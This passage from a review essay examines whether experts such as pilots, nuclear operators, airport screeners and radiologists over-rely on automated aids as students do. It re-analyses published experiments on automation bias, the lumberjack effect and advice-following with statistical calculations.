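The pilots' figure is the percentage of people who made an error when they had one opportunity. The students' figure, 65%, is the percentage of opportunities that led to an error when each person had six. All but one of the students with the aid (about 97%) followed at least one wrong direction, but only 23% followed all six, so the students' rate depends on the measure used. A fairer comparison would use each student's response to the first wrong direction they received, before they had a chance to learn from it.

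One event per pilot also leaves a wide margin of error. With a sample this size, a result of 100% is compatible with a true rate of about 85%. A single event also cannot show how often pilots follow false warnings in general, because far fewer of them might have believed a false message about a cabin door.

The stakes also differed, since the students risked nothing. A pilot who ignores a real engine fire may lose the aircraft, but an airliner can fly and land safely with one engine shut down. If *p* is the probability that the fire is real, shutting the engine down is better when *p* times the harm from ignoring a real fire exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm from a needless shutdown. For example, suppose ignoring a real fire is 50 times as bad as a needless shutdown. The pilot should then shut the engine down whenever *p* is above about 2%.

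Following the warning may therefore have been reasonable even for a pilot who had noticed that some signs were missing. This doesn't explain why so many pilots remembered signs that were absent, or justify failing to check the engine instruments, which takes a few seconds. But a pilot who checked them, remained unsure and shut the engine down to be safe would have behaved sensibly, and would be included in the 100% along with one who never looked.

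The students knew that the gauges were always right, so whenever the aid contradicted a gauge, the correct response was clear. The pilots had no such rule, and they knew that any single instrument can fail. They also had years of experience with warning systems that rarely give false alarms.

### The evidence for complacency in experts

The experiments on pilots support the conclusion of Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that experts too show automation bias. Pilots followed wrong advice about engines, routes and ice. In the three experiments that included a comparison condition without the advice, pilots did better in that condition.

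The review had much less evidence for its other conclusion, that experts also show complacency. It relied on three studies of experts, only one of which also had a non-expert group.

Galster and Parasuraman (2001) tested general aviation pilots with instrument ratings, which qualified them to fly by instruments alone. The pilots flew a simulator with an engine alerting system of a type found in real aircraft. They detected fewer engine malfunctions when they had the system than when they monitored the engine themselves. This answers one objection to the MATB experiments, because the pilots could recognise both the task and the automation from flying. It doesn't show how these pilots would compare with airline captains, because general aviation includes private flying, and someone can hold an instrument rating without ever flying for a living.

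Metzger and Parasuraman studied air traffic controllers. Singh and colleagues (1998) tested both pilots and non-pilots, so theirs was the only one of these studies that could show whether experts were complacent as often as non-experts. Studies that tested only experts could show only that complacency occurs in experts.

Parasuraman was an author of the review and of all three studies. That is no reason to doubt any of them, but independent laboratories had contributed little to this part of the conclusion. Several research groups ran the experiments on automation bias in pilots, although Mosier worked on more than one of those experiments.

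The review's conclusion is therefore sound if it means that experts also make these errors. It doesn't establish that they make them at the same rate as students, and most of the studies it relies on could not have tested this.

Some evidence suggests that adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between the person and the machine as conditions change, can help both groups. Parasuraman's group reported that it improved performance on flight tasks for pilots and non-pilots. In later experiments with instrument-rated pilots, shifting tasks according to the pilot's workload worked better than a fixed arrangement. This suggests that pilots, like students, monitor better when they do a task themselves for part of the session.

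### Nuclear operators and the lumberjack effect

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from nuclear power plants and concerns the degree of automation, which is how much of a job the automation takes over, from collecting information to choosing an action and carrying it out. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation. With more automation, people did better and had less work as long as everything functioned. When the automation failed, they did worse, and they had less situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what the system is doing. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

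Hardly any of those experiments tested real operators in realistic settings, a drawback that Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Jamieson and Skraaning had already questioned whether such data could support design decisions for complex workplaces in their 2018 paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. If the effect depends on inexperienced people doing simple tasks, a designer who limits automation in a control room because of it could make the plant less safe.

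Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the prediction with licensed nuclear operators, using data from a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, a Norwegian research programme with a simulator of a full control room. Crews tested the plant's pressure relief system by following a procedure, either manually or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. The failure in the experiment was a valve that did not close.

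Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides, also describe a similar experiment on a French simulator. The results of the two experiments differ from the prediction in several places:

| Measure | Predicted effect of more automation | French simulator | Halden simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | Better | Better | Not measured |
| Performance in a failure | Worse | No effect found | No effect found |
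| Situation awareness | Worse | No effect found | Better |
| Workload | Lower | No effect found | No effect found |
| Operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulties | More difficulty | Not reported | More difficulty |

The French experiment is weak evidence about experts. Most of the participants were engineers, although a table in the same slides lists them as licensed operators. They worked alone instead of in crews and did not have to use the procedure system. The published statistics are consistent with as few as six participants, if each used every version.

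The Halden experiment is better, but its most striking result, a rise in situation awareness, is weakly supported. The slides give a *p*-value of 0.05 for the rise, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to a value slightly above 0.05, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The analysis also appears to treat each operator as a separate data point. Members of a crew talk to each other and look at the same plant, so their scores are unlikely to be independent, and treating them as independent overstates the strength of the evidence. The experiment gives little reason to think that automation improves operators' awareness, but it does provide some evidence against a large loss, as far as its measure of awareness can be trusted.

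Jamieson and Skraaning had other reasons for doubt. In a 2009 experiment at Halden, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators unfamiliar with such automation stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the records for episodes in which a crew had lost track of the process and found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the crew had kept up. After experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. However, the experiment was exploratory, and its planned comparisons covered factors such as staffing and displays, not the amount of automation.

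They also tried to measure how automated a real job is. For six realistic scenarios from a 1998 experiment, they counted the controllers, safety devices and automatic programs involved and how long each was active. Almost any ranking of the scenarios was possible, depending on the formula, but none reproduced the plant experts' ranking. More automation in a plant usually comes with a different task, whereas a laboratory experimenter can automate one more step and change nothing else. This makes it harder to predict from laboratory results what would happen in a plant.

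### Whether the nuclear test was a proper one

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the Halden test. The most important is that the automation never failed. The faulty valve was part of the plant, and the procedure system kept working correctly while the operators dealt with the fault. Wickens and colleagues argue that a proper test would have made the procedure system unavailable without notice, or had it suggest a wrong step or leave out a critical fact. An aid that helps people manage faults might well improve their handling of a faulty valve if the aid itself keeps working.

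This objection is convincing for automation bias. The operators were never given wrong advice, and the aid never failed silently, so the experiment could not have recorded the errors that Skitka's students or the airline pilots made. The objection is less convincing for the wider claim that automation makes people lose track of a process. If a computer carries out most of a procedure, its operators could become slower to notice a faulty valve even when the computer makes no errors. The Halden experiment was a reasonable test of that possibility, and it found no such effect.

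Another objection concerns the measure of situation awareness. Operators were asked how important various plant parameters were at a given moment, whereas Wickens and colleagues wanted to know whether operators knew the parameters' current values. An operator can know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open, so a good score may reflect licensed operators' extensive general knowledge of the plant. In their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning anticipate criticism of the measure and point out that it had responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment. This shows that scores vary with the situation, but not that they reflect knowledge of current values.

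The sample was also small, with eight crews in each condition. A comparison of two conditions with the same eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, at more than one standard deviation of the crews' difference scores. A moderate harm from automation could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment also failed to detect the predicted reduction in workload, as one would expect if it was too insensitive to detect either benefits or harms. In their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning defend the method by arguing that other experiments in the same laboratory, using much the same methods, had found the expected effects. A Bayesian analysis would help because, unlike a non-significant result, it can estimate how strongly the data favour "no effect" over an effect of a given size.

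Wickens and colleagues also complained that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between that and performance when automation fails. And they thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' own ratings too readily. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties with more automation, as the lumberjack model predicts. But the airline pilots' false memories are a reason to be cautious about self-reports, and operators may feel out of touch with a process that they are managing well. The ratings are a warning sign, but the performance data neither confirm nor rule out a problem.

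In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to all five objections and said that the critique had misrepresented them on one point. They stood by their sceptical conclusion and again warned designers that the lumberjack model lacks supporting evidence from complex workplaces.

Both sides are right about the weakness in the other's evidence. A meta-analysis with hardly any real operators can't establish how large the effect is in a control room, and an experiment in which the aid never fails can't show that licensed operators cope well when it does. The icing experiment is closer to what Wickens and colleagues asked for, because its participants were pilots and its aid did give wrong advice. In 2001, the display that told pilots what to do caused more harm when it was wrong than the display that only showed where the ice was, as the lumberjack effect would predict.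 But this was a single experiment with nine pilots per group, and its follow-up replicated the result only in part.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure of automation. In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson examined several airline accidents and proposed a classification of automation failures. Failures in real accidents were more complex than an aid that goes silent or names the wrong fault. A laboratory aid that fails in one simple way is useful for finding causes, but professionals may face a failure they can't easily trace to either the automation or the equipment.

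Suitable participants are also scarce. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has drawn its data on human performance from licensed operators in experiments at Halden and in recorded training scenarios, and from published laboratory studies of novices outside the nuclear field. It has since extended its own experiments to include formerly licensed operators. Training scenarios could supply more licensed crews than any single experiment, but training teaches crews to handle faults, and a crew that expects a fault may watch the plant more closely than on an ordinary shift.

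## Students and trained experts on the same task

To find out whether students or trained experts over-rely more on automation, researchers have to give both groups the same task and aid. Few have done so, partly because a task that students can learn in a short session tends to leave out much of what the experts know.

### Pilots and non-pilots

In 1998, Singh and colleagues used the MATB to compare pilots, who had flown about 440 hours on average, with participants who had no pilot training. Both groups showed complacency, but the pilots detected more of the automation's failures.

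Better detection by pilots doesn't by itself show that flying experience protects people from complacency, because pilots may be better at monitoring gauges with or without automation. In a hypothetical example, pilots catch 95% of faults by hand and 65% with automation, while non-pilots catch 80% and 50%. The pilots do better in both conditions, which would matter to an airline, but automation lowers both groups' detection rates by the same 30 percentage points.

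A pilot with 440 hours is also less experienced than the people to whom researchers apply these results. In the United States, an airline captain needs 1,500 hours just to get the licence. The pilots' advantage probably owed little to knowledge of aircraft systems, because the MATB's gauges don't model an engine. More likely causes are practice at dividing attention between instruments and the traits of people who take up flying.

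Victor Riley studied when people choose to use automation at all. In *Issues Associated with Operator Use of Automation*, he warns flight deck designers about both over-reliance and under-reliance, and concentrates on how pilots decide whether to switch automation on. He also ran experiments in which students and airline pilots did a simple computer task that they could hand over to automation. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) report that the pilots were more inclined to use the automation than the students were.

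This is consistent with the MATB result, because a pilot can hand over more tasks than a student and still monitor them better. The finding also suggests that a habit of using automation, formed at work, can carry over to an unfamiliar machine, though a higher rate of use isn't in itself evidence of misuse.

### Crews of students and crews of pilots

Skitka's experiment on two-person student crews had a counterpart with professional pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots flew a simulator while the students did a simpler task, so the two groups' error rates aren't comparable. The studies are still useful for comparing whether the same remedies work on both groups.

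One remedy, adding a second person, seemed to help neither group. Skitka tested 48 students alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped monitor the display while working through 75 multiplications of two-digit numbers, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Across all conditions, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events for which the aid gave no alert, and followed 3.25 of its six wrong directions.

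The experiment could still have missed a useful benefit from having a partner. The number of omission errors varied so much between crews that a comparison of 48 with 48 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one error in six. If a co-pilot had prevented a third of the misses, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

The evidence from pilots is weaker still. Skitka says that the NASA study had only two-person crews and no control group of solo pilots. Pilots working alone therefore have to come from another experiment, and any difference between the two experiments could hide or mimic the effect of a partner. So the agreement between the groups is weaker evidence than it seems. Students doing sums are also a poor model for airline co-pilots, who are trained to cross-check the other pilot.

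The other remedy was training about omission and commission errors, which reduced only the students' commission errors. *Automation bias and errors* (2000) reports the same result, but it seems to describe the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication. The pilots' results can't show whether this training works equally well on professionals. The best predictors of a pilot's performance were how well the pilot did on a separate control flight and how important the event was.

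Student experiments tend to leave out differences in importance between events. A pilot knows that a wrong altitude matters more than a wrong radio frequency and can monitor accordingly. In Skitka's task, all gauges mattered equally. An expert could miss as many events as a student but fewer of the dangerous ones, and a simple count of errors would not show the difference.

### Experience with farm vehicles

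Most of these studies concern aviation, but Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, used a simulated agricultural vehicle. Participants did a tracking task by hand while an imperfect automated system warned them of obstacles. Sanchez treated spacebar presses as a sign that a participant was not relying on the system. Participants with experience operating agricultural vehicles were less likely to rely on the alarms than those without.

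This appears to conflict with Riley's result, in which the professionals used automation more. The tractor drivers and Riley's pilots both had domain expertise, but the pilots also had long experience with other automated systems. Airline pilots spend their working lives with automation that rarely fails, whereas someone may drive a tractor for years without an automatic obstacle detector.

Sanchez also varied the kind of mistake the system made. How people relied on it depended on whether it tended to give false alarms or miss obstacles, and on whether an alarm was on at the time. This is reasonable, since frequent false alarms are a reason to doubt the system only when it sounds an alarm, while frequent misses are a reason to doubt it when it is silent. A difference between experts and novices found with one kind of faulty aid may therefore not appear with another.

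The same research also compared age groups, which matters because experts are usually older than students. Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding reliance on automation*, tested 60 younger and 60 older adults on a virtual combine harvester. In the dissertation, older adults appeared as willing as younger ones to use automation if it was reliable enough to reduce their workload. They also adapted to its characteristics, but more slowly. In a short session, this slower adaptation could easily be mistaken for an effect of expertise. For example, if an aid starts to fail halfway through, an older professional may keep following it longer than a student does, for reasons unrelated to the profession.

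### A simplified nuclear plant

Nuclear researchers have built the Rancor microworld, a much-simplified simulation of a nuclear plant, to compare students with trained operators. Students can learn to run it, and licensed operators still recognise it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2020) gave preliminary results in *Comparison of Human Performance between Operators and Students Using Rancor Microworld Simulator*. The full experiment had 20 professional reactor operators and 20 trained students, and measured time, errors, workload, situation awareness, patterns of attention and the number of actions taken.

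In an earlier trial, four licensed operators performed better than students and unlicensed operators from previous studies. The licensed operators also said that the simulation represented real plant control well. Four people are too few to estimate the size of the advantage, and some of it could come from differences between the studies, which a shared task is supposed to prevent.

None of the six measures records whether anyone followed or checked an automated aid, which is a larger limitation. An operator may run a simulated plant faster than a student and still accept a wrong diagnosis just as readily as the student. To compare reliance, researchers would have to add an aid to the simulation and make it fail. Rancor would suit this experiment because researchers have already trained both groups to use it.

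A full-scale simulator would make better use of the operators' knowledge. According to *Novices as models of expert operators*, the US nuclear regulator changed its rules after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and plants must now have simulation facilities for licensing tests and operator training. But students would need extensive training before researchers could use these simulators to study their reliance on automation, because with too little training their errors would mostly reflect confusion about the controls.

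### Airport screeners and students

The most detailed comparison comes from baggage screening, where students can attempt the professionals' task with little preparation. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) tested 30 certified screeners and 31 students, one of whom they excluded for very poor performance. They showed each person 265 X-ray images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Participants had to click on the suspicious item before rejecting a bag.

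The researchers randomly gave half of each group an automated aid. Participants could switch freely between three levels of support. The first gave no help, the second put a red frame around the whole bag if the aid detected a weapon, and the third framed the suspicious item itself. If the aid detected nothing, it displayed "No target" at the second and third levels.

The aid was 75% reliable and never missed a weapon. It failed either by raising an alarm over a harmless bag or by framing the wrong item in a bag that contained a weapon. The researchers told participants only that it might sometimes fail.

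| Measure | Screeners without aid | Screeners with aid | Students without aid | Students with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Weapons marked in the right place | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |
| Compliance rate | – | 76% | – | 58% |
| No-alarm agreement rate | – | 96% | – | 88% |
| Trust rating (1–7) | – | 4.27 | – | 3.95 |

The aid significantly raised the students' sensitivity but not the screeners'. Showing that it helped students more requires a test of the difference between the two gains, and that test gave a *p*-value of 0.06, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The screeners' average gain was only 0.04, but the spread of their scores is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.18 to a gain of about 0.26. The evidence that the aid helped students more is stronger for marking the weapon in the right place, where they gained significantly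 more than screeners.

Students had more room to improve, so their larger gain is unsurprising. An experiment on students alone would therefore have overstated the aid's value to an airport.

The two agreement rates are harder to explain. Chavaillaz and colleagues had predicted that students would follow the aid more, but screeners agreed with it more often, both when it raised an alarm and when it did not. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly. (The published test statistic for trust is 1.825, whereas the means and standard deviations in the table give about 0.8. Neither value is significant.)

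The researchers think the expert screeners judged the aid more accurately than the students did. They note that the screeners' compliance rate of 76% was close to the aid's 75% reliability, and that the screeners agreed with 96% of its "No target" messages, which were 100% accurate. Students fell below both benchmarks. On this reading, the screeners had worked out how far to follow the aid and used it to confirm their own decisions, while the students used it as a guide.

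### Agreement without reliance

A simpler explanation is that screeners are right more often than students. They would therefore agree more often with a fairly accurate aid even if they ignored it, because both they and the aid would usually be right.

In a set of 200 bags, 100 of them with a weapon, the aid fails on 50. If these failures are split equally, with 25 false alarms over harmless bags and 25 alarms that frame the wrong item in a bag with a weapon, the aid raises 125 alarms, 100 of them over bags with weapons, and gives 75 correct "No target" messages. A perfect screener working without the aid would agree with 100 of the 125 alarms (80%) and all 75 "No target" messages (100%). The real screeners' rates were close to these, at 76% and 96%.

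This also shows that 75% is the wrong benchmark for compliance, because it is the share of all bags that the aid handled correctly, not the share of alarms that were right. Of the 125 alarms, 80% were for bags that contained a weapon, but only 60% would have framed the weapon itself. The students' compliance rate of 58% is close to that 60%, so by that standard they would be the well-calibrated group. However, a match between two percentages is weak evidence that participants judged the aid correctly.

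The published results allow a rough estimate of how often each group would have agreed with the aid while ignoring it. Chavaillaz and colleagues did not make this estimate. It uses each group's hit rate (*H*), the share of weapons that people report, and their false-alarm rate (*F*), the share of harmless bags that they reject. Since 80% of the aid's alarms concern bags with weapons, someone who ignores the aid would comply with it at a rate of:

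0.8 × *H* + 0.2 × *F*

All of the "No target" messages concern harmless bags, so the no-alarm agreement rate would be 1 − *F*.

The paper gives sensitivity (d′) and response bias (*c*, a person's leaning towards "no") instead of *H* and *F*. Under the standard model of detection, *H* = Φ(d′/2 − *c*) and *F* = Φ(−d′/2 − *c*), where Φ converts a score on the normal curve into a proportion. For screeners without the aid, d′ is 2.29 and *c* is 0.43, so *H* is about 76% and *F* is about 6%. Their expected compliance rate is therefore 0.8 × 76% + 0.2 × 6%, or about 62%.

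The table gives the results of this calculation for people who worked without the aid, people who worked with it, and the averages of the two. The last two rows give the rates the researchers observed.

| Basis | Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Compliance | No-alarm agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without aid | Screeners | 76% | 6% | 62% | 94% |
| Without aid | Students | 48% | 11% | 41% | 89% |
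| Average of both | Screeners | 80% | 7% | 66% | 93% |
| Average of both | Students | 58% | 13% | 49% | 87% |
| With aid | Screeners | 84% | 9% | 69% | 91% |
| With aid | Students | 67% | 15% | 57% | 85% |
| Observed | Screeners | – | – | 76% | 96% |
| Observed | Students | – | – | 58% | 88% |

If everyone ignored the aid, screeners would still comply with it more often than students, by about 22 percentage points on the first basis, 17 on the second and 12 on the third. The observed gap was 18 points. The first basis is the most appropriate because it uses people who worked without the aid, whereas the hit rates of those who had it already include its effects. On that basis, the difference in detection skill is more than enough to explain the screeners' higher compliance. This difference would also produce a gap of about 6 points in no-alarm agreement, compared with the 8 observed.

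The estimate assumes that the aid's failures were split equally between misses and false alarms, though replacing 80% with the researchers' figure of 75% changes the gaps by less than two points. It also assumes that bags with false alarms were no harder to judge than other harmless bags. If the aid tended to mistake the same objects for weapons as people do, agreement would be higher for both groups. Finally, converting a group's average d′ and *c* into rates only approximates the average of its members' rates. The estimate is precise enough to show that skill alone could produce a gap of about this size, but not to measure how much of the gap skill leaves unexplained.

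### What the aid did change

Participants did not ignore the aid. Screeners agreed with its alarms about 14 points more often than people without the aid would have, and students about 17 points more often. With so few participants, the three-point difference between the groups is not meaningful, but there is no sign that the alarms influenced screeners more than students.

The aid also made both groups more willing to report a weapon, which raised their estimated hit rates and, to a smaller extent, their false-alarm rates. (According to the paper's discussion, people with the aid reported fewer weapons, but its figures for response bias imply the opposite.) The screeners' sensitivity stayed about the same, but with the aid they caught more weapons and sent more harmless bags to be searched, a trade-off that an airport might well accept.

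If experts were better at judging the aid, they should have followed its true alarms and rejected the false ones. The compliance rate combines responses to both. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that screeners followed about 44% of the false alarms and students about 21%, which would mean that the screeners' judgement was worse. But these figures are uncertain because the compliance rate comes from only 12 of the 15 screeners with the aid, while the hit rate comes from all 15. The other three worked almost entirely without support. If the 12 had a hit rate only five points higher than the 15, the figure of 44% would fall to 24%. The researchers could resolve this by counting responses to the false alarms alone.

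Leaving out those three screeners, who relied on the aid least, also makes the groups less comparable, because no student was left out for the same reason. The screeners' average therefore covers only the 12 who chose to use an aid, while the students' average covers all the students who had one.

The explanation that experts judged the aid's reliability more accurately could still be true. Someone who can recognise a gun in an X-ray image can tell when the aid is wrong, and so can learn how reliable it is without being told. But the screeners had the same brief practice with this aid as the students, and algorithms for detecting guns and knives were still on trial at airports. Nobody asked either group how often they thought the aid was right, and the paper recommends that future studies do so.

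The researchers also point to a correlation between trust and compliance among students (0.56) that was absent among screeners (−0.06). With 15 students and 12 screeners, the two correlations don't differ significantly.

By one standard, the students relied on the aid too little, as Zhou's students did with a 90% reliable one. They would have judged more bags correctly by always giving the aid's answer, which was right for 87.5% of the bags, assuming again that its failures divided equally. With the aid, students were right for about 76% of the bags and screeners for about 87%, on the same rough conversion from d′ and *c*. Students correctly marked 57% of the weapons, but would have found 75% by always clicking on the framed item.

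The experiment can't show whether screeners become complacent. The aid flagged every weapon, so nobody could miss one by relying on the absence of an alert. That is probably the more dangerous error at an airport, where very few bags contain weapons. Half of the bags in this experiment contained one, which would keep anyone looking.

### Differences that come with expertise

Chavaillaz and colleagues could assign the aid at random, but not the profession. The screeners' average age was 46 and the students' was 26. Fourteen of the 30 screeners were women, compared with 24 of the 31 students. These differences don't bias estimates of the aid's effect within each group, because the aid was assigned at random there. They could bias comparisons between the groups, and the findings on agreement rates depend entirely on such comparisons.

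Motivation may matter as much as age. Screeners must pass regular tests in image recognition to do their jobs, so they may have treated an hour of finding guns and knives as a test of their competence, even if the researchers assured them it wasn't. Students had no professional reputation to protect. A more motivated person searches more carefully, which could raise both sensitivity and agreement with the aid. In other experiments, concern for their reputation could instead make professionals reluctant to accept help.

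The screeners also had little experience, 16.5 months on average and at most 36. This may matter more for their reliance on an aid than for their skill at finding weapons. Chavaillaz and colleagues cite a study of 5,717 screeners in which the large gains from computer-based training came within about the first 50 hours. Habits of reliance may take longer to form, so someone who has used an aid for ten years could be more likely to have stopped checking it than a screener in her second year.

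Giving both groups the same task can also prevent experts from using some of their expertise. Screeners normally see X-ray images in colour, but students can't interpret the information in the colours, so the researchers showed everyone greyscale images. They also left out explosives and electric shock devices, which students would not recognise. The screeners were still far better at the task, but the researchers acknowledge that they might have needed the aid more on bags containing harder items.

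The same task can be more demanding for students than for experts. The students and the screeners both had 20 seconds per bag, but the students rated the time pressure at about 12 out of 20 and the screeners at about 7. Because workload affects complacency, researchers could mistake an effect of workload for one of expertise. They could adjust the task until both groups found it equally hard, for example by giving students more time or easier bags. But they would then be testing whether expertise changes how people use an aid under the same strain, rather than how the groups would differ at the same workplace.

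Testing the same people before and after training would remove most of the differences in age and personality. Researchers could test newly hired screeners on their first day and again after certification, and compare them with people who had spent the same months in another job. The comparison group is necessary because everyone would have had more practice at the task by the second test. A year's training won't produce the habits of a ten-year career, but any change in reliance would be much easier to attribute to the training.

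Such a study would also need more people than any of these comparisons had. With 15 people in each group, the true difference must slightly exceed one standard deviation, a very large effect, for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For example, screeners rated their trust in the aid 0.32 points higher than students did on the seven-point scale, but their true average could plausibly be anywhere from half a point below the students' to more than a point above it, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean that the two groups trusted the aid equally.

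Testing whether an aid affects experts differently from students takes even more people. The aid's effect on sensitivity differed between screeners and students by about one standard deviation, but this difference was not statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, the researchers would have needed about 32 people in each of the four groups. For a difference half as large, they would have needed about 125 in each group, or 250 screeners and 250 students.

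## Junior and senior clinicians and baggage screeners

Comparing junior and senior members of one profession avoids several problems of comparing professionals with students. All the participants have the training and recognise the task, so researchers don't have to simplify it for half of them. They also have similar reasons to do well, since a first-year radiologist presumably wants to find a tumour as much as a consultant does.

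Researchers can't assign seniority at random. Senior staff are older, trained at a different time and stayed in a job that others left. Junior doctors are used to consultants overruling them, so a junior who defers to an aid may do so out of habit rather than lack of skill. The meaning of "senior" also varies between studies. Among baggage screeners it can mean more than a year in the job, while in one study of radiologists the cutoff was 12 years.

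### Cancers that the software did not mark

Experienced people can do worse with an aid than without one. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues tested experienced readers of mammograms (breast X-rays) with software that marks suspicious areas. Of the cancers that the software failed to mark, readers found 46% without the aid and 21% with it.

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, warn against assuming that complacency is the cause. In their mammography study, the software could worsen decisions even among readers who said they distrusted it. One of their alternative explanations is that readers learn from experience that an unmarked area is usually harmless, and so search unmarked areas less or want stronger signs of cancer before they recall a patient for tests.

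Some of this is sensible. In an invented example, a reader sees a feature with a 10% chance of being cancer and recalls patients whenever the chance is above 5%. The software marks 80% of cancers that look like this and 20% of the harmless features. If it leaves this one unmarked, the chance of cancer falls to about 2.7%, and the reader doesn't recall the patient. Over many patients, this rule spares healthy women a recall, but the reader misses some cancers that they would have caught without the software.

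Earlier studies had found that the software helped readers on average or made no difference, but Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for others. In 2013, Povyakalo and colleagues reported that it helped weaker readers and hindered stronger ones.

### Gains from correct advice and losses from wrong advice

That result may seem odd unless we distinguish how much correct advice raises a person's accuracy above its unaided level from how much wrong advice lowers it. People often confuse the two by assuming that whoever gains most from an aid also depends on it most, and so suffers most when it is wrong.

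Let *u* be a clinician's accuracy without the aid, and let *f* be the probability that the clinician switches to the aid's answer when the two disagree. Assume for now that *f* is the same whether the aid is right or wrong. Correct advice can help only on cases that the clinician would have got wrong, and wrong advice can hurt only on cases that the clinician would have got right. Therefore:

gain from correct advice = *f* × (1 − *u*)

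loss from wrong advice = *f* × *u*

If juniors and seniors switch equally readily, juniors gain more and lose less, because they have more errors to correct and fewer correct answers to give up. Juniors lose more only if they switch so much more readily than seniors that they give up more correct answers despite having fewer. The table shows an invented example of each case, with gains and losses in percentage points.

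| Readiness to switch | Group | No aid | Correct advice | Wrong advice | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups 50% | Juniors | 50% | 75% | 25% | 25 | 25 |
| Both groups 50% | Seniors | 80% | 90% | 40% | 10 | 40 |
| Juniors 80%, seniors 25% | Juniors | 50% | 90% | 10% | 40 | 40 |
| Juniors 80%, seniors 25% | Seniors | 80% | 85% | 60% | 5 | 20 |

Juniors gain more in both examples, but they lose more only in the second.

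The average effect of an aid also depends on how often it is right. If it is right with probability *r*, and no less often on the cases that the clinician finds hard, accuracy changes by *f* × (*r* − *u*) on average. The aid then helps anyone less accurate than it is and harms anyone more accurate. This is consistent with Povyakalo's result and with *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance* (Huegli, 2021), which found that the benefit to airport screeners depends on both the aid's reliability and their unaided performance.

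### Wrong suggestions at three levels of experience

The best-known figures on seniority come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

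When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. All three groups rated around 80% correctly when the suggestions were correct.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* gives 80% as the readers' accuracy with correct advice, not their accuracy without any. The fall from 80% therefore combines what readers gained from correct suggestions with what they lost from wrong ones.

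The formulas above can roughly separate the two. Gain and loss add up to *f*, so *f* equals the fall in accuracy, which was 60 points for inexperienced readers and 37 for very experienced ones. Dividing accuracy with wrong advice by 1 − *f* then gives an estimate of unaided accuracy.

| Readers | Correct advice | Wrong advice | Estimated accuracy without aid | Estimated gain | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
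| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% | 30 | 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 24 | 32 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% | 10 | 26 |

By these estimates, correct suggestions helped inexperienced readers much more than experienced ones, while wrong suggestions harmed both groups about equally. Inexperienced readers deferred to the suggestions more often, but they had fewer correct ratings of their own to abandon. The estimates assume that readers followed correct and wrong suggestions equally readily, which is probably false. Checking the estimates would require a group that read the same mammograms without suggestions.

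The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists. But its error rates shouldn't be applied to hospitals, because 30 per cent of the suggestions in the main set were wrong and the 27 readers were split into three groups, leaving few in each.

### False alarms on brain scans

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes the missing comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with an AI aid and once without. On some scans, the aid marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The table shows how often readers gave these scans the lowest rating, which meant that nothing looked suspicious.

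| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The three groups did about equally well without the aid, so they had about the same number of correct ratings to lose. In this case, the inexperienced readers lost more because they were more susceptible to wrong advice.

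The weakness is that there were only nine readers, about three per group, and the 30 ratings in each row are repeated judgements by the same few people. Even if all three inexperienced readers had changed more than any of the three very experienced ones, a two-sided test that compared readers instead of ratings could not give a *p*-value below 0.10. The measure is also sensitive to small doubts, because a reader who moved one step up the scale no longer counted as calling the scan unremarkable, even if they still thought an aneurysm unlikely.

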